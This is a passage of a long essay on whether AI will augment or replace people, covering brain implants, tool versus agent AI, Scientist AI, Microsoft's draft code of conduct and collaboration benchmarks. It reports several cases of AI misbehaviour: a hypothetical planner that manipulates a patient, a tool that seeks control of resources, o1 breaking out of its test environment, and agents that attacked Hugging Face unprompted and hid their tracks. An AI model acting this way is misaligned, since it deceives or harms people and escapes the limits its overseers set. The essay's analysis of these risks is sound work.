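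Some work requires a person by definition. Thompson and his co-authors point out that nobody watches sport to see the ball reach the net efficiently. This protects athletes from replacement, and perhaps priests and some teachers, but it does little to protect augmentation in Engelbart's sense, which was about solving problems.

### Changing people so that they keep up

If people are the slow part, another answer is to make them faster. In a brain-computer interface, a computer reads signals from the brain and in some cases stimulates it. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has said that such devices might eventually produce superhuman intelligence. Erler and Müller summarise his reasoning as a choice between becoming obsolete and merging with AI, but find it much less clear what merging would involve.

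Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities. By early 2026 Neuralink had implanted its chip in about 20 people, most of them paralysed, who could move a cursor by thinking. Its first patient reached about eight bits a second, close to what people manage with a mouse. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who could converse through an implant at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% correct. This is a large gain for someone who cannot speak intelligibly, but only about a fifth of ordinary talking speed. Vinge thought a link of 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second.

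Healthy people have little reason to accept brain surgery for augmentation. The devices available without surgery are mostly headbands that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Some Chinese schools have tried one that is supposed to measure pupils' attention, but Erler and Müller report doubts about whether it does.

A much better connection would not solve the problem either. Suppose the person in the ten-hour job spends 15 minutes of the remaining hour reading and typing, and a perfect implant cuts that to nothing. The job falls from 1.09 hours to 0.84, and the person still accounts for 89% of it, because the remaining 45 minutes are spent thinking, which the implant does not speed up. Even if engineers truly merged brain and machine, the brain would be the slow part, and there would still be pressure to route work around it.

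Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known advocates of halting frontier AI, has a different reason to want smarter people. He thinks the first superintelligence must be given the right goals on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards, and that today's researchers cannot reliably tell whether a plan for doing so is sound. Considerably more intelligent people might be able to, or might at least notice when they couldn't. They would also start with human concerns, which a machine may lack. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, therefore want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, and they regard enhancing human intelligence as a promising use of the time gained.

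This is a case for augmenting people before building highly capable AI. It avoids the weakness of Musk's plan because nobody would be building machines that the enhanced people had to keep pace with. Vinge's worry about an elite still applies, and great increases in intelligence might also change someone's values. Someone who thinks companies can correct AI systems as they go will see much less need to wait.

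Genetic methods of augmentation are slow or unproven. Geneticists estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Even if the gain were far larger, a child conceived in 2027 might not start doing research until around 2050. Editing the genes of adults would be quicker if it worked, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and nobody has shown that editing them in an adult brain would raise it.

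Machines improve on a different timescale. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the cost of computing for AI falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Total effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow ten-billion-fold over the same decade. For each copy of an AI system running today, it could then be possible to run more copies than there are people.

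Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On these figures, eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers, and tenfold annual growth in computing capacity would close that gap in four to seven years. Nobody knows whether operations per second is the right measure of a brain, so this is only a guide to how steep the trend is.

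The cost of automation may also start to fall more slowly. Thompson and colleagues note that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold increase. Both kinds of progress eventually meet physical or mathematical limits. They also cite an estimate for computer vision that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That would give embryo selection time to matter, whereas a fourfold annual fall in cost would not.

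Unless AI development halts, enhancement will almost certainly arrive too late to keep people ahead of AI. Barnett and his co-authors attributed the absence of human cloning to its slow returns, and by the same reasoning, companies will neglect enhancement too. They do expect people to "elevate our own cognition" eventually, but as one of the benefits of full automation, whereas Yudkowsky wants enhancement to come first.

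### Whether a temporary fit is enough

Whether aims that fit together for ten years count as compatible depends on how far ahead someone is planning. A company planning its next product can correctly treat them as compatible. A 16-year-old choosing a profession needs the answer to hold for 50 years, and a government designing schools needs it to hold for longer. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that Amodei thinks programmers working with AI now outperform either alone, as people working with chess programs once did, and that this period may be "very brief". Anthropic sells such AI programs, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, although it is not obviously flattering.

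How this period ends also affects workers' pay. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, machines take over a skill's last task only once wages have risen to the cost of replacing the person, and pay does not suddenly drop. If computing power is plentiful but the task requires a better algorithm, companies automate it as soon as someone finds one, and the people who did the task lose their wage premium at once. Software has so far looked more like the second case.

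Workers' lost income would be easier to replace than their importance to the economy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving displaced workers a small share of the rapidly growing output, and Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. He ends by arguing that money would not make up for no longer being needed. If half of all workers stopped today, he says, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI hardly anyone would notice.

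Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the consequences could be catastrophic. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Brynjolfsson's point about the bargaining power of employees applies equally to the taxpayers and soldiers a state needs. That power weakens as AI takes over the labour, and later more of the decisions. This could happen without an AI rebellion or any single breakthrough. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, even as people collectively lose the means to object. On this account, augmentation has a political value that Engelbart's definition leaves out, because it keeps people doing necessary work that they can refuse to do.

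*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because people who see their position slipping can vote, strike or pass laws long before they are powerless, and any of these could slow AI down. But they have to act in time. As machines take over more necessary work each year, strikes do less harm to employers, and the people who might have gone back to that work lose more of the skills it requires.

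## The view that general AI should be built as a tool and not as an autonomous agent

Supporters of tool AI want to make AI as capable and general as possible but leave the choices and actions to people. The definitions allow this, because capability and autonomy are separate scales. People who think augmentation is temporary assume that once a machine can do a job, somebody will let it do the job alone, and supporters of tool AI want to prevent that.

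The case is strongest where people lack knowledge more than labour. A doctor who cannot explain a patient's symptoms mostly needs the right diagnosis, and a chemist trying to improve a battery mostly needs to know which material to try. A system that answered such questions better than any expert would be very valuable even if it did nothing else, and the doctor and the chemist would still have work to do.

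### Reporting a plan instead of executing it

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

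Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as both starting by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. A programmer who can separate the two steps can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought practically all software could run this way, so he expected general AI to do the same.

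A tool of this kind lacks an agent's speed and initiative. It cannot act while its user is asleep or fetch the information it needs. Karnofsky suggested that the tool could instead explain why more data would help and how to collect it. He also suggested that people could drop parts of their review once they had seen that the process worked as intended. As with Horvitz's email assistant, people would give the system more autonomy if it had a good record, so even the original version of tool AI did not set a permanent limit.

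Yudkowsky replied the same year that both of Karnofsky's steps hide hard problems. No program can score every possible action, so a planner has to find good candidates some other way. For example, mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to show that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and to write a program that finds such solutions. A tool that made better plans than people would have to do similar research and write its own programs, so it would be much less like a route planner.

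Explaining the system's recommendations to users is also difficult. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no person can work out unaided whether the protein will fold as predicted. Developers could reward the system for making its users understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on users. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, ending the disease at no cost.

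Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a partial answer to the problem of manipulation. An AI adviser rewarded for how things turn out gains by steering its clients' decisions, but one rewarded for predicting what would follow from each option gains nothing by making one option sound better. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce appealing messages.

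The protein example matters more for augmentation. Someone who approves a plan they cannot evaluate can still veto it but has left the thinking to the AI. Tool AI ensures that a person makes the choice, but that person may understand it no better than before.

### General ability from limited services

Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube argument suggests that a strong planner would need to do open-ended research. Drexler argues that the ability to do such research does not have to belong to a single agent. In his model, comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is the ability to provide any service people want, including the development of new services.

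Suppose a farmer wants to detect lameness in cows from video, and no such product exists. A development service asks what the farmer needs, suggests a design, trains and tests a model, and then monitors and upgrades it. The finished model only detects lameness and cannot redesign itself. Another service might design a better development service, so AI could improve AI very quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

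Drexler argues that broad knowledge need not lead to broad goals, and gives translation as an example. A translation system might benefit from knowing psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its task is to turn one text into another, and it is finished when the text ends. Training it for both quality and efficiency penalises any computation that does not improve the translation. Drexler therefore expects stronger optimisation to narrow what a system does, even when the system knows far more than any person.

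Drexler's model has no single system that learns from its own experience and pursues its own long-term projects. He thinks customers would lose nothing, because a set of services that can produce any new service could already do whatever such an agent could. He allows agents as products if their tasks are limited, so his proposal is less strict than Karnofsky's.

It also offers less augmentation. Drexler expects "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks", and the farmer need not learn anything about lameness. People keep mostly the choice of goals. In financial markets and on battlefields, he expects the need for speed to push tactical decisions towards machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave more time to evaluate advice, so he sees little pressure to hand them over. This is a good reason to expect some people to remain in charge even if no law requires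 it. But most employees do not make strategic decisions, so his argument gives little reason to expect that they will keep their work.

### Leaving out one property

Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants humanity to close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. He is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In the 2025 version of his essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers this combination unacceptably dangerous, but thinks developers can make powerful, controllable tools that have only one or two of the properties.

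| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | High | Low | High |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| GPT-4, as OpenAI released it in 2023 | Low | High | High |

Aguirre expects systems with all three properties to replace people, and tools that lack at least one to augment them. This is plausible for jobs with varied tasks, because a person has to supply whatever the machine lacks. GPT-4 could draft a marketing plan, but somebody had to ask for it, notice what it had left out and put it into practice. The proposal would mean giving up a general agent that could run the whole campaign.

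Driverless cars are a difficult case for this argument because they can replace drivers without being general. A machine can eliminate a narrow job without combining all three properties, so Aguirre's rule is better at preventing an uncontrollable system than at protecting a particular occupation.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for a capable system without autonomy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others, and they argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and do nothing except estimate probabilities. Removing either the goals or the ability to act should be enough, but they restrict both in case one safeguard fails.

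Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

probability of the data if the theory is true × prior probability of the theory,

where the prior falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one takes 10 bits to state and the other 13. If each extra bit halves the prior, the shorter theory gets 8 times the weight of the longer one, or 8/9 against 1/9. If the shorter theory implies that a new drug is safe and the longer one implies that it is harmful, the system reports an 11% chance of harm. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and give a confident answer. A hospital that refuses risks above 1% would reject the drug until someone had collected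 more data.

Several other features should stop the system from influencing events. It treats a written sentence as an observation to explain, and the sentence's truth as only one possible cause, so it does not simply imitate what people write. It keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, so that an election forecast, for example, could not become more accurate by swaying voters.

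Of these proposals, Scientist AI has the most to offer intelligence augmentation. It would express its theories as causes and effects that scientists could ask about in increasing detail, and it could identify the experiment most likely to settle an open question. Scientists might gain new concepts as well as answers, which would be cognitive transformation. But Bengio and colleagues expect the most precise answers to remain partly opaque, much as a physicist who knows the laws of fluids cannot fully explain a quick guess about how water will flow.

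The lack of memory is also a drawback. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argued that a good extension of a person needs an accurate model of its user, but a Scientist AI would start afresh with each question. A user who wanted help with a project over several months would have to supply the history every time. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using neural networks much smaller than those of the leading laboratories. No one knew whether the design could match ordinary models on general tasks.

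### Whether agents would outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents because agents earn more and learn better. The argument about earnings again relies on Amdahl's law, since a person who has to approve each trade slows a trading system down however fast the algorithm becomes. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, as when someone looking up a route would often rather not drive.

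How much the delay from human approval matters depends on the pace of the work. A trading firm could not survive a week's delay. A company that spends ten years developing a drug would hardly notice if a scientist took a week to approve the molecule, since a week is about 0.2% of that time. Tools can therefore compete where decisions are slow and important, which is also where Drexler expects people to keep control.

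Gwern's more original argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that gets data at random. Suppose the smallest effective dose of a drug lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Trying doses at random would take roughly 1,000 trials to find the threshold to the nearest milligram. A system that always tried the middle of the remaining range would need about ten, because each trial halves the range.

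Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Training it to predict the moves of human players made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself and learning from the results of its moves made it superhuman. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is true, but it doesn't show how much better the best agent would be, and it leaves out the greater harm an agent can do.

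Tool AI can do many of the things on Gwern's list, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a question, because they take place entirely inside a computer. Bengio and colleagues even use AlphaGo to support their own design. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, so a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs without interacting with the outside world. Scientist AI would similarly practise on examples generated from its own theories.

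Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are complete and known. No one has such rules for biology or for running a restaurant, and a system that can try things out will learn about them faster than one that depends on people to supply data. Scientists could run the experiments a tool suggests, though this would take longer. Tools are probably at the greatest disadvantage in skills that consist of acting, such as gripping an object or operating a computer. Supporters of tool AI can accept worse performance there, since they don't want AI to have those skills.

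But a company or country that restricts itself to tools may still lose to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competition between laboratories and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that countries will agree more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits from safer systems. Karnofsky argued that someone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore safety theory, so the world would need security measures anyway. Neither reply addresses Barnett and colleagues' argument that restrictions on highly profitable technologies rarely last.

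### Turning a tool into an agent

Competitors might not even need to develop a separate agent. Bengio and colleagues explain how a user could convert Scientist AI into one by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and including the results in the next question. The surrounding program would then supply the memory and the goal that the AI itself lacks.

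In March 2023, weeks after GPT-4's release, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that made the model act as an agent by running it in a loop. The model broke a goal into tasks, attempted them and used the results to choose what to do next. It often got stuck repeating steps and rarely finished anything difficult.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. A planning system looks for the best use of its owner's resources, and the system is one of those resources. Asked how to cut a hospital's energy bill, it might correctly conclude that the cheapest plan is to let it run the heating. An honest tool would propose this openly and the hospital could refuse, but the managers would then have to explain why they had rejected the best plan.

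Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a safeguard. It would estimate the risk of each question and answer and block those whose risk exceeds a limit. They want the copy to be at least as capable as the system it monitors. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it would not stop someone who stole the model and removed the monitor. They accept that technical measures would need the support of laws and treaties.

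### What has happened since 2024

For about a decade, Karnofsky's forecast looked right. GPT-4 was remarkably general but had very little initiative, and most people used it by asking questions. Developers then began to train models specifically to act. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, and OpenAI released a similar agent in January 2025. Coding agents soon followed, and agents became central to what the leading companies sell.

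Gwern was therefore right that AI would shift from tools toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, attributes the shift partly to users wanting agents. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that a model trained on hard problems will use whatever means of action it finds, but weaker evidence against Scientist AI, whose only possible output would be a probability.

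Drexler's design has had mixed results. People still make many strategic decisions, at least in software, where Anthropic found that Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions. However, the agents mostly run on a few very general models, and giving them a limited task has not always limited what they do. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sometimes tried to cover their tracks. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, nobody had asked them to attack it. The incident does not refute Drexler's design, because he wanted developers to limit a system's resources and information as well as its instructions. But it shows that a leading company was deploying agents without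 effective limits of that kind.

### Limiting autonomy without giving up agents

Recent attempts to limit AI's autonomy mostly accept that it will act. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft formed a superintelligence team that would put human control ahead of maximum capability. The team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company also had to find ways of "accelerating technology at the same time".

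Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Under the draft, models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and make their actions understandable to human auditors. They may not set their own goals or widen a task beyond what someone has authorised. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. Absolute limits, on matters such as weapons capable of mass harm, take priority over the policies of the business that deploys the model, which take priority over the preferences of individual users.

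NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft is willing to give up some capability, generality or autonomy where human control requires it. The company had not used the draft in training and planned to revise it after six weeks of public consultation, then use it to guide development from 2027. It described the code as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its current models behave. Nobody can yet know how much the rules would reduce capability, or whether models trained on them would follow them under pressure.

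The draft restricts an agent's freedom to choose its goals much more than its freedom to choose the steps towards them. A Microsoft agent could work alone for days, as long as it stayed within its task and stopped when told. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a 2025 position paper, sets a similar limit, ruling out systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Karnofsky's limit was much stricter and would not have let the machine act at all.

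This difference matters for augmentation. Microsoft's overriding objective, as quoted in WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), is "that humans must retain meaningful control over AI". A factory owner can completely control a plant that employs nobody. Similarly, an agent that obeyed every rule in the draft could still do an accountant's entire job. Tool AI in Karnofsky's sense at least leaves the accountant something to decide and do.

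Even the milder restrictions have a commercial cost. Customers notice when an agent refuses to finish a task but seldom learn about the harm that the refusal prevented, so a rival with looser rules will look better in most comparisons. Suleyman called the July hack "a warning shot" and said it was time for the laboratories to coordinate. If they all adopted the same limits, none would lose customers to the others by being careful, but a laboratory outside the agreement would gain an advantage over all of them.

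## Does aiming at augmentation change which capabilities are built?

Microsoft plans to use its code of conduct in training, and Bengio and colleagues would change the training goal so that their Scientist AI has no goals of its own. For the aim of augmentation to affect more than its advertising, a laboratory would also have to build its models differently.

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first, they train a neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Predicting well takes many kinds of knowledge, such as arithmetic for the last line of a worked sum and some medical knowledge for a doctor's reply on a medical forum. This stage is the same whether the finished model will advise people or replace them.

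In the second stage, post-training, developers choose tasks and rewards. They may show the model examples of good answers, reward the answers people prefer, or set problems with checkable solutions and reward the correct ones. For example, they can train a coding agent by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. Then they build a product around the model, with tools, memory and a user interface.

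Weston and Foerster propose training models for research collaboration, but they accept that general improvements already give models some of the necessary skills. The dispute is over how much targeted training adds and whether the skills it targets differ from those needed for automation.

### Agents that show their work

Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case that aiming at augmentation changes which capabilities are built. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), they accept that automation is sometimes good but argue that AI research puts too much into it and ignores technical problems that matter only when people and machines work together.

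One of these problems is that most AI systems are "black boxes". Developers judge them by the final output, and users seldom see the steps that led to it. Unger and Narayanan want "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that people can intervene before the work is finished. A lawyer could then reject one precedent and see how the argument changed, instead of having to accept or reject a finished brief.

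They trace the black-box approach partly to training data. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, may produce a similar painting but cannot take anyone through the steps of making one. Software is the main exception, because public code repositories record how programs developed. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable free public record.

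Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had to train coding agents to output only compiled binaries, the files of machine instructions that computers run and people can hardly read. Programmers could request a program and test it, but they could not easily find a faulty line, change it or learn from the agent's solution. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would replace software engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. They want to do for other professions what code repositories and coding agents would do for software engineers in that world.

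The thought experiment shows that two equally able systems can differ greatly in how much room they leave for people to take part. It is weaker evidence that readable output protects jobs. Real coding agents write source code that people can read, yet software is where companies have deployed agents most widely. The agents learned to do this work from the same repositories that make it readable.

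Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" in which companies such as Mercor collect records of how professionals work, and Meta studies its own employees, often to automate more jobs. The same records could help developers build white-box agents. Aiming at augmentation would therefore have little effect on which data developers want, and more on what they reward a model for doing with it.

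Another of their problems is speed. They compare a slow model to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. If a user needs two minutes to think about each answer, a system that takes 20 minutes to reply allows fewer than three exchanges an hour, while one that takes ten seconds allows about 27. The two aims diverge here because models often do better when they reason for longer, and larger models tend to be slower. Thinking Machines found its larger models too slow for live conversation. A laboratory that wanted agents to finish tasks overnight would have much less reason to accept a weaker model in exchange for speed.

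Unger and Narayanan hope to steer AI from the bottom up, through the market. There is some demand for agents whose work people can follow, even at Anthropic, which relies heavily on autonomous agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, so employees began building tools to see what the agents were doing. Those tools help people supervise more work, though they don't necessarily help people understand it.

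### Coding agents and the people who use them

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a position paper that Unger and Narayanan cite, complain that researchers mostly try to raise an agent's score on ever harder tasks that it does alone. They propose measuring four other qualities:

- Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches the user's.
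- Steerability is how well the agent responds when the user intervenes, which also requires it to stop at points where there is a real choice to make.
- Verifiability is how often the user's judgement of the output matches the truth.
- Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions.

An agent that scores higher working alone may not be the better assistant, and the clearest reason is that its work may be harder to check. Suppose agent A writes 100 changes to a program and 70 are correct. Its code is long and tangled, so the programmer accepts 60 of the correct changes and 20 of the 30 faulty ones. Agent B also writes 100 changes and gets only 60 right, but its code is short and clear, so the programmer accepts 58 of the correct changes and only 4 of the 40 faulty ones. The programmer judges 70% of A's changes correctly and 94% of B's. Most teams would prefer B, which adds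 2 fewer good changes but 16 fewer bugs, although A scores higher on a benchmark that counts correct solutions.

Current training seems to favor something like A. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Wang and colleagues found that agents consistently wrote longer solutions than the reference ones, even as their success rates rose. Automated tests are only a partial remedy, because when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the programmer has to check that the tests capture what was wanted.

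Adaptability gets even less attention. About 850 tasks in SWE-bench come from a single project, Django, but solving one has no effect on how an agent approaches the next. A human colleague who had fixed 850 problems there would know the project's conventions very well.

Some researchers reply that laboratories should work on capabilities first and leave augmentation to product designers. Wang and colleagues respond with the example of OpenAI turning GPT-3, a research model, into ChatGPT, a popular chatbot, by training it on people's preferences. The example supports both sides. This post-training greatly expanded what people could do with the model, but it worked because pretraining had already supplied the knowledge.

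### Spotting an error in a proof

The argument against a separate augmentation agenda is that helping someone well at a task takes nearly all the ability needed to do it. An assistant that checks mathematical proofs is a good test of this claim because checking a proof and finding one look like different skills.

A well-known false proof that all horses are the same colour starts with a single horse, which has one colour. If every group of *n* horses has a single colour, then in any group of *n* + 1, all the horses but the last share a colour, and so do all but the first. These two smaller groups overlap, so all *n* + 1 horses must match. The step works for every *n* except 1, because with two horses each smaller group contains only one horse and the groups do not overlap.

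To catch this, an assistant has to follow every step and think of trying the smallest case, but it doesn't have to invent a proof. If the author has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program with no mathematical insight can check it. But most mathematicians leave steps out, and the assistant then has to decide whether a gap is harmless. It can only be sure by filling the gap, which means proving something, or by finding a counterexample, so it needs more mathematical ability the more the author leaves out.

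A good proof checker also helps developers build a machine that finds proofs. Suppose a model produces a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If a perfect checker identifies the correct ones, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of a proof, and 5,000 give more than 99%. Developers can also reward the model for attempts that pass, so that later attempts improve. A laboratory that set out only to help mathematicians check their work would have built a large part of an automated mathematician.

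A project aimed at augmentation would not have built a complete system for automating proofs, since automation needs a more reliable checker. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of false proofs would be a great help to a careful mathematician. But if it filtered 1,000 attempts of which only one was correct, it would pass about ten false proofs along with the correct one.

The assistant in turn needs skills that an automated mathematician could do without. It should point to the step from one horse to two, not just say that the proof fails. A student might learn most from a hint to try two horses, while a referee with 40 pages left to read wants the error named at once. To tell these users apart, the assistant needs a model of the person, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold argued extenders do in general.

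Sometimes a good assistant should also hold back its conclusion. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, criticises AI that recommends a decision and then defends it, and prefers "pre-conclusive" tools that offer evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis. With such a tool, a doctor who suspected pneumonia would see which findings fit and which did not, and would still make the diagnosis. But a system that can assemble this evidence well can almost always reach a verdict too, so Koon's principle changes how the system uses its ability and leaves the ability much the same.

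### Experiments on collaboration

Several groups have tested how far collaboration depends on the model, and how much developers can add afterwards. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) kept the models the same and changed what the agents could do. One type of agent worked alone. Another could also message the user and wait for the user to continue. Users could also edit the shared work at any time. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat their autonomous counterparts in 86% of comparisons on planning trips, 74% on analysing tables and 66% on writing a paper's literature review.

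These gains required no new training. They came largely from information that only the user had, such as a dislike of early flights. *Human Agent Framework* (2025) similarly argues that current systems are limited by the lack of a way to represent collaborative work as its goals shift, not by AI capability.

Extra actions were not always enough. In simulations where a language model played the user, GPT-4o working alone delivered a travel plan within the step limit 87% of the time, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. The simple collaborative version delivered only 75% of the time, with a quality of 0.64. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.48. On data analysis, the collaborative version did worse even when it delivered. With real users, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of cases and situational awareness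 failures in 40%. They used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Post-training might fix these kinds of failure.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried such training in *CollabLLM*. Developers usually reward a model for each reply separately, which encourages it to answer at once even when the request is vague. Wu and colleagues instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, with another model playing the user. They rewarded replies that led to a good conversation, meaning one that completed the task, kept the user's reading and writing short, and engaged the user. Under this rule, asking what tone an article should have can receive a higher reward than drafting it immediately.

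They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model from Meta. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, and one of four versions they trained. All the scores come from simulated conversations, and a language model judged interactivity.

| Version | Hard maths problems solved | Code that passed tests | Interactivity in document editing, out of 100 |
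|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 9.3% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 12.5% | 11.0% | 62 |
| Trained for collaboration | 16.5% | 13.0% | 92 |

Training for collaboration doubled the model's interactivity score. It also improved the model's maths results, but the model still failed about five problems in six because collaboration couldn't make up for a small model's limited mathematical ability. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with AI assistants. Those who used the collaborative model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time, although neither measure shows whether they understood their subject any better.

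*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents doing real paid work, describes Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson's proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together and researchers score the joint result. A laboratory that competed on these scores would have a reason to build skills that benchmarks that test AI alone don't measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls for a similar change and concludes that its importance outweighs the difficulty of running the tests.

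Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice in *CentaurEval*, with 45 expert programmers and five language models. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with AI 31.11%. But Luo and colleagues chose tasks to produce this pattern. They hid requirements in diagrams, old code and vague instructions, and kept a type of task only if a standard model solved no more than 5% of the examples and each leading model no more than 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down people without AI. The result shows that a person and an AI together can solve problems that neither can solve alone, but it does not show how common such problems are.

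Luo and colleagues also intended the benchmark to push models towards the reasoning of human experts, and they released 450 tasks for testing models alone. Developers who want to automate programming can use a collection of tasks where human input still matters to decide what to work on next.

### What workers want and what companies build

An augmentation goal might also change which tasks developers choose. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over tasks completely, after thinking about job security and how much they enjoyed the work. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current AI could do the same tasks.

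Workers on balance favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free time for more valuable work. Licklider made the same argument for handing preparatory work to computers.

Shao and colleagues then divided the surveyed tasks into four zones, according to whether workers wanted automation and whether AI could provide it. They matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks those companies worked on, and found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers had little desire for automation. They present this as a serious mismatch, but workers did not favour automating about 54% of tasks. If the zones use the same cut-off, companies choosing tasks at random would have fallen in those two zones more often than the real ones did. They make a narrower, more convincing case that start-ups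 crowded into software and business analysis and neglected many tasks that workers wanted automated.

Shao and colleagues also report that workers in 45.2% of occupations most often chose an equal partnership with AI. The question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", though the paper treats the answers as what workers want. A worker who doubted the AI of early 2025 might have answered "moderate collaboration" and still have preferred to hand the task over once the AI could do it. Among the 28% of participants who expressed worries about AI at work, the most common worry was that it was not accurate or reliable enough, which better models could resolve.

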